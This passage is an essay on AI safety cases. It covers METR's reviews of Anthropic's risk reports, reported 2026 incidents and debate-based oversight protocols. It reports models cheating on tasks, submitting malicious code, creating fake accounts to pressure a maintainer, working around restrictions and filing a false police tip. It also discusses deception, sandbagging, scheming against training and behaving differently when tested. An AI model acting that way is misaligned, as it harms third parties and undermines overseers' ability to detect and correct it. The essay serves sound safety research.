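METR therefore accepted that the assessment had found no problems but was unsure whether it would have detected any that existed. This uncertainty matters most for the three pathways where Anthropic relied mainly on the claim that the model had no inclination to do harm: widespread poor work on safety research, corrupted training data and manipulation of government decisions. METR rated the reasoning on all three as having significant issues.

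Anthropic's best evidence that its methods could find hidden goals came from exercises where investigators examined models trained or instructed to misbehave. In one exercise, an automated audit caught the problem in seven out of ten cases. In another, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three sabotaging models without flagging either of the two normal ones. But most of these models were not specially trained to conceal the behaviour, and they were weaker than Opus 4.6.

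In its own tests, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although it hadn't used identical methods to look for cheating. Cheating on a software task is much less serious than sabotage, but the reviewers were concerned that if the assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour, it might also have missed something worse.

They also criticized the staff survey. Five of the 16 participants first said that the model could already replace a junior researcher or was likely to be able to within three months. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR couldn't tell how much pressure they had felt. Even 16 sincere negative answers would be weak evidence. If the participants were a random sample and 17% of all staff disagreed, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 16 did (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). The survey also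 measures what staff believe rather than what the model can do.

The survey question was close to a sub-prediction because it had a three-month deadline, but it lacked a test to settle the answer. METR wanted falsifiable predictions about the long tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete. For example, Anthropic could have predicted with 80% confidence that, within three months, no outside team would get the model to finish more than one in ten tasks that take a skilled person a week. After Anthropic revised the report in March, METR withdrew two of its significant objections. In one of them, METR had asked Anthropic to state more clearly, and ideally in testable form, which abilities sabotage would require.

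### What weeks of public use added

METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. It relied on later evidence even more in May 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide report from February. That part argued that models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe.

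METR (2026) found that this section did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research.

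The record after release therefore provided support that the sub-claims were meant to provide. A developer doesn't have that record when it decides whether to release a model. METR's agreement in March and May means the conclusion was probably right, but it doesn't show that the published argument would have justified the release by itself.

A few weeks in which no problem is discovered are also much better evidence for some sub-claims than for others. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a major ability that the tests missed, and a 70% chance that the public would discover such an ability within weeks if it existed. If nobody does, the reviewer's 10% estimate should fall to about 3%. If the 10% estimate is instead for a tendency to sabotage research inside the company, which would have only a 5% chance of being discovered in that time, it should fall only to about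 9.5%.

Anthropic expected a substantial part of the sabotage risk to come from its internal use of the model, which the public can't observe. It also acknowledged that a misaligned model might do nothing noticeable for many months after release, though it thought this very unlikely for current models.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next company-wide report covered events up to 15 July 2026, including a model called Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal one. It divided misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown but pervasive, and unknown and limited to particular situations. For each kind, the risk is a product of three terms, so the total is

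risk = Σ (chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

This structure is clearer than the earlier reports' because it shows which term each argument is meant to reduce. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the formula is true by definition and hard to use because nobody can measure its terms.

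The first claim was that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. Anthropic noted that many of the other claims would fail if this one did. For example, if there were a 5% chance that the claim was false, and the risk would then be 100 times as high, the expected risk would be about six times what it would be if the claim were certain (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95). The case where the claim is false would account for 84% of that expected risk.

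Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The caution was sensible, but the published rating was higher than the one the sub-claims pointed to. A reader can't tell how large an incident would have to be to raise the rating again.

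The report also described a clear failure of a sub-claim about biological weapons. Anthropic's filters were supposed to block dangerous biology, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. An automated search flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

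Anthropic then raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", as a developer should when the facts contradict a checkable sub-claim. But the gap lasted eleven months, and the February report had not considered these platforms.

No outside organisation had reviewed the August report when it came out, and a trust with the power to request a review had not done so. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal records, and published the model's criticism that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The exercise was useful, but Mythos 5 is itself a Claude model and may miss the same problems in Claude models that Anthropic's other automated tools miss.

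### How the sub-claims compare with the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5's hacking ability with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute found no resulting harm, according to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

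Anthropic had also reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents involving real outside systems. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether there were others.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that nobody detected and reported this for two months.

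| Earlier sub-claim | What the incidents suggest |
|---|---|
| The alignment assessment finds the misbehaviour that matters | Weaker |
| Anthropic would notice misaligned actions in time to respond | Weaker for test systems, less clear for the internal coding tools that it monitors most |
| Models have no dangerous, consistent goals | Little changed |
| Models can't hide complex plans from Anthropic | Largely untested |
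| Models can't steal their own weights, corrupt training data or manipulate governments | Untouched |

The incidents fit a pattern that Anthropic had described in February, when it attributed most of Opus 4.6's misbehaviour to excessive eagerness to finish assigned tasks. They don't show that any model has a long-term goal of its own, but a model can do harm without one. Attacking a stranger's software to complete a test is much more serious than the examples in the February report, such as sending unauthorised emails.

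An assessment can also miss misbehaviour because it is rare. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, an audit of 2,000 scenarios would have a 96% chance of finding none, if incidents were equally likely in every run. Anthropic had allowed for this in February by assuming that Opus 4.6 might have rare, undiscovered forms of misalignment. METR had also suspected undetected misbehaviour. Both expectations held up for Anthropic's models in general, but they were too vague to score, and most of the evidence comes from models other than Opus 4.6.

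The evidence on detection is less reassuring. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic found the three incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back, and asks whether it would notice something worse. This is a strong objection because several of Anthropic's arguments rely on the lack of observed sabotage as evidence that there was none. Anthropic could reply that it watches its internal coding sessions more closely than its test runs. That is plausible, but it is a separate sub-claim that needs its own evidence, such as how quickly staff find deliberately planted misbehaviour.

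It is debatable whether the July attack met Anthropic's condition for doubting its audit methods. The attack was an unexpected action by a model that Anthropic had assessed, and Anthropic later called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But the condition also requires that the action could substantially raise the risk from a listed pathway, and those pathways concern AI developers and governments, not volunteer software projects. A developer that wants to be held to such a condition should specify in advance which kinds of action count.

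Later Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the apparent improvement may not carry over to real use.

### A failed test that changed a release

OpenAI had a sub-claim fail before release. In September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

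This is good evidence that alignment tests can affect a commercial decision, but not that they predict harm, because nobody will observe what GPT-6.1 would have done in public use. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the pass becomes weaker evidence, because the model's behaviour may have improved mainly in situations like the tests. Tests that played no part in the adjustments would help show whether it improved more broadly. METR recommended that Anthropic set some aside for this purpose.

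### What developers have to publish and who checks it

OpenAI's forecasts from deployment simulation are much narrower than Anthropic's sub-claims, but they give rates that someone can compare with those in real use. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon instead describes how the model behaved in tests designed to tempt it into sabotaging safety monitoring, and it did not sabotage the monitoring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers several companies.

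American state laws require documents and incident reports more than predictions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements from January 2027, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These incident reports could supply some of the outcomes needed to score sub-claims. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, so a short deadline would not have helped much with the false police tip.

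Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits by law, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have made voluntary commitments to the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Reuters reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

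None of these measures requires developers to attach a probability and a deadline to their sub-claims. An auditor can check whether a company followed its published procedure, but a claim that a risk is "very low" is much harder to check. Control over the audit also matters. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR saw the unredacted report and asked more than two dozen questions, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove only sensitive information.

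## What can a fully checked set of sub-claims still miss?

A catastrophe can still happen after every sub-prediction has come true. It may happen in a way that nobody listed, or the argument connecting the sub-claims to the conclusion may be wrong. A false sub-claim may also pass because no reviewer can find the error. Hostile review has uncovered gaps like these, but nobody knows what share of them it finds.

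### Routes that nobody listed

In the cyber example, someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the safeguards or the monitoring, so two of the three barriers would be irrelevant, however well they had done in tests. If the listed routes carry a risk of 0.1% and the unlisted routes 0.5%, making every listed route perfectly safe would remove only a sixth of the total risk.

Engineers have tried for decades to list every route to an accident. The best-known attempt is the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the US government. His team drew event trees, which trace an initial fault forward through each safety system that might stop it, and fault trees, which trace a system failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The study estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year,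 with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,000.

In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but not its precision. They couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but were certain the study had understated the uncertainty. They also pointed out that no such tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. Analysts can only try to show that what they left out adds little to the risk.

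That is hard to show. In March 1975, while the study was still in preparation, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to check for air leaks. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling. The study dealt with fire only briefly, but later analyses found that fire was among the largest sources of risk at some plants. In 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The study had listed small leaks as an important route to a core melt, but it had paid little attention to operators who turn off a working safety system because they think they should.

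By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. The table compares their accident record with the study's estimate, leaving out smaller accidents in early and experimental reactors.

| Core melts counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, with three reactors at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 0.1% |
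| Worldwide, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 3.7% |
| United States only (about 3,600 reactor-years) | 1 | 1 in 3,600 | 16% |

The worldwide accident record suggests that the estimate was several times too low, but the study analysed two American designs, and the Chernobyl reactor was very different from both. The American record alone is too short to show whether the estimate was too low. Suvrat Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, compared the worldwide record with the industry's own predictions and ruled those predictions out with very high confidence. A reasonable reading is that careful experts got within a factor of ten, but they had operating records for pumps and valves, and AI developers have no such records for their safeguards.

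The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle on one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was 39% if the engineers were right and about one in a million if the managers were.

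Feynman also cited a much simpler estimate: 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought 1 in 50 might be fair for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The simple count was far closer to the truth than the managers' figure, partly because it included rockets lost to causes that no analyst would have thought to list.

A developer can count smaller AI incidents in this way, although nobody can count catastrophes. Before release, it could publish its list of routes and predict what share of the next year's incidents will fit one of them. If 17 of 20 incidents fit, the list missed 15% of them. The 2026 attack on a volunteer software project and the false police tip would both have been hard to place among Anthropic's listed pathways to catastrophe. This score is only a rough guide, because mild incidents and disasters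 may happen by different routes.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a complete list of routes can lead to a wrong conclusion if there is a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb tested as Castle Bravo exploded with a force of 15 megatons. Its designers had expected about six because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react, and checking the rest of their calculation would not have revealed the mistake.

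Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety argument supplies only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose it puts the risk at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance of a flaw, and the risk would then be one in a thousand, the total is

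0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The table keeps the risk after a flaw at one in a thousand and varies the other two numbers.

| Risk stated by the argument | Total with a 1% chance of a flaw | Total with a 0.1% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 109 in a million | 101 in a million |
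| 1 in a million | 11 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 10 in a million | 1 in a million |

Lowering the stated risk from one in a million to one in a billion barely changes the total risk. To support a yearly risk below one in ten million, the developer would have to put the chance of a flaw in the argument below one in 10,000. Few arguments deserve that much confidence, as METR's doubts about the reasoning in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report suggest.

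A flaw can also make an argument overstate the risk. But when the stated risk is one in a million, the true risk can be at most one in a million lower, and it can be much higher.

The weakest input is the risk if the argument is flawed, which is the risk a reader would have estimated without the argument. A reader who puts it at 10% rather than one in a thousand gets a total risk of about 1,000 in a million. People who disagree about AI risk will therefore still disagree after reading the same safety case, unless they are nearly certain it is sound.

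Adding a second argument lowers the estimated risk more than making the first one more precise. If two arguments each support a risk estimate of one in a million, and their flaws are independent, both are flawed in only one case in 10,000. The total estimated risk then drops from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. If the arguments share a tenth of their flaws, the total is about 2 in a million.

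### Errors that no judge can find

Someone can also split an argument in a way that hides its mistake. Researchers discovered this while studying debate, a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer. One breaks its argument into parts, the other chooses a part to challenge, and they continue until the dispute is small enough for a human judge to settle. Researchers hoped that a judge who saw one small part could trust the whole argument, because an honest opponent would always challenge the weakest part.

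In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported tests of this method with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest illustration uses a huge number that is the product of two primes. A standard test can prove that such a number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits the claim in two:

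- there is no prime factor below some number X;
- there is no prime factor above X.

Both debaters know that the claim is false for at least one half of the range, but neither knows which half. If the honest debater could reliably tell, they could find the factors, and the number is too large for that. The dishonest debater can then split each range again, and almost every small range that a judge checks will contain no factors.

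Barnes and Christiano don't think this exact trick would fool judges for long, because judges could learn to distrust it. But they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. In these arguments, the debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Honest arguments looked much the same. Two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

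Suppose a safety argument depends on all 1,000 of its steps, and at most one of them is false. A reviewer who checks ten steps at random will miss the false step, if there is one, 99% of the time. If the reviewer initially thought the argument was 50% likely to be sound, ten successful checks should raise that only to 50.3%. Checking every step would reveal any false step if the checks were perfect. But if each step is 99.9% likely to be true after checking, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is only 37%.

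Experts often have good reasons for a belief but can't turn those reasons into steps a layperson could verify. Accepting only short, checkable arguments would therefore exclude much of the correct claims a capable AI system could make. Allowing longer arguments would let in obfuscated ones.

### Rewarding honest uncertainty

A newer form of debate removes the need to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two AI systems different jobs. The prover makes a claim and splits it into sub-claims, and the estimator only has to say how likely each is to be true. One debate runs as follows:

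1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rules compare these with the estimator's earlier probability for the whole claim. The prover earns a reward by correctly predicting whether that earlier figure was too high or too low, and loses if the prediction is wrong.
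5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's figures.

Suppose the prover makes ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can report that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with the whole claim being false. If the prover picks a sub-claim at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the prover gains nothing by hiding the error.

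Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover that knows the answers and has a suitable argument can secure a positive average reward against any estimator. They also prove that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the reward for lying close to zero without needing vastly more computing power. However, each extra sub-claim per step multiplies their bound on the estimator's computation by more than eight. With ten sub-claims per step, the bound is about 84 million times what it is with two, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that split into very few parts at a time.

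A suitable argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims can't cause a large error in the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a small number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

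ρ is higher for an argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true. By the union bound, a 1% doubt about each sub-claim can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, the drug example needs about 64 debates. The argument with ten necessary sub-claims needs about 1,000, which is no better than challenging sub-claims at random. Many safety arguments also need all of their sub-claims to be true.

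An honest prover loses if its only argument is unstable. This errs on the side of safety, but it means the protocol could reject a developer's correct safety argument. The guarantees also hold only on average over many questions, so the protocol could still occasionally give a wrong answer on a question that matters.

The proof is about how to catch flawed arguments, and an earlier version contained a hidden error of its own. Its main theorem was wrong because of the way it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

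Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) summarises the original version of the protocol. Barnes objected in the comments that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 work, which called for a way to tell complicated honest arguments from obfuscated ones. The protocol rejects both. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of the problem, and also said that the prover and estimator need similar knowledge and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator couldn't defend against. An outside auditor with a weaker model than the developer's would be in the estimator's position.

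The only training test so far failed for more basic reasons. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small open models to play both prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover hardly changed, and its sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support. They attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, but their largest model had only eight billion parameters and their debates were short. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, and they don't regard the result as a refutation.

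### A safety case that depends on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how much could depend on such a protocol. Their imagined system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The case has four main claims:

- training has taught the agent to play the debate game well;
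- playing it well means giving correct answers nearly all the time;
- further training during use stops the error rate from rising;
- the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

Obfuscated arguments could make the second claim false. The sketch treats debate as a less demanding substitute for an enormous process in which human judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. If a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, debate and the full process give different answers. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind as the solution. That solution also requires stability, and they left the space for evidence of stability blank.

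Other parts of the sketch are missing too. A model might deliberately avoid good strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. The human judgements at the bottom of the debate must also be free of large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues say the sketch can't yet support a strong argument.

Even a finished version would not cover a model that could cause a catastrophe with a single mistake. The fourth claim relies on the agent working in an offline data centre that the company regularly resets. A top-level claim about public release could not rely on these restrictions.

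### Looking for the gaps

A developer can at least write down what its argument assumes. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to list and justify their assumptions, and have outside experts review the justifications. Their list of assumptions for tests of an existing model is much like the sub-claims of the inability argument described earlier. The first is that the evaluators have considered every relevant threat. They propose halting development if the developer can't justify such assumptions.

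Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify the claim that a list of threats from human attackers is complete, since they could hire people who think of the same attacks. They see no good way to justify that claim for an AI acting on its own, which might notice routes that people don't. Declaring that completeness is an assumption stops a developer from treating a list of known threats as if it were complete, but it doesn't reveal the routes that people missed.

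In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason why a step in an argument might be wrong. Barrett and colleagues recommend searching for defeaters in stages. The team that writes the safety case first imagines that it has failed and asks why. Coworkers who didn't work on it then attack it, followed by outsiders. The developer revises the case after each round. Critics are used because authors are expected to be biased towards their own conclusion, and critics have the opposite bias, like opposing lawyers in court.

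Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of a small language model act as experts and estimate the probability that each of eight doubts, or defeaters, about a published cyber safety case held. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the eighth, that a model might scheme to resist the extra training meant to bring out its abilities. If the eight were independent, the chance that none of them held would be about 1 in 3,700. The case was a template, and Barrett and colleagues expected further work to remove most of the doubts. The similar estimates for seven quite different problems also suggest that the model couldn't distinguish between them well.

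They also propose a score for deciding which defeater to investigate first:

score = (probability that it holds + gain in confidence if refuted) / effort

The three inputs (probability, gain and effort) run from 0 to 1, and a developer can weight them. One defeater, that new kinds of attack can go unnoticed for weeks, has a probability of 0.75, a gain of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, so it scores 1.38. Another, that commercial pressure might stop the company from shutting the model down, scores 0.85. But because the score adds probability and gain, a defeater with a probability of 0.9 and a gain of 0, meaning no effect on the conclusion, would score 1.5 for the same effort and go to the top of the list. Multiplying probability by gain would avoid this, and would make the unnoticed attacks about four times as urgent as the commercial pressure.

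The evidence that outside review works consists mostly of individual successes, and nobody keeps a record of the reviews that missed something. Barrett and colleagues cite a review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One participant partly credited reviewers who weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe. The Lewis group identified the overconfidence in the *Reactor Safety Study* before the accident at Three Mile Island, and Anthropic corrected a claim about its own training in response to METR's questions.

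Reviewers also need to understand what they are reading, which may become harder as developers use AI to write safety cases. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that such documents can look coherent even when no one responsible for the decision understands them. They propose that decision-makers list the parts they don't understand and show that they can explain the case, use it to make predictions, and challenge it. They worked through an example with a fictional robotics company but haven't tried the tests on real decision-makers.

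Two independent reviews can show roughly how many gaps remain. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals turn up in both of two separate catches, and software engineers have used the same method for bugs. If one team finds 12 gaps, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four have yet to be found. The estimate is too low if both teams find the same gaps easy to see, and it leaves out any gaps that neither team can recognise.
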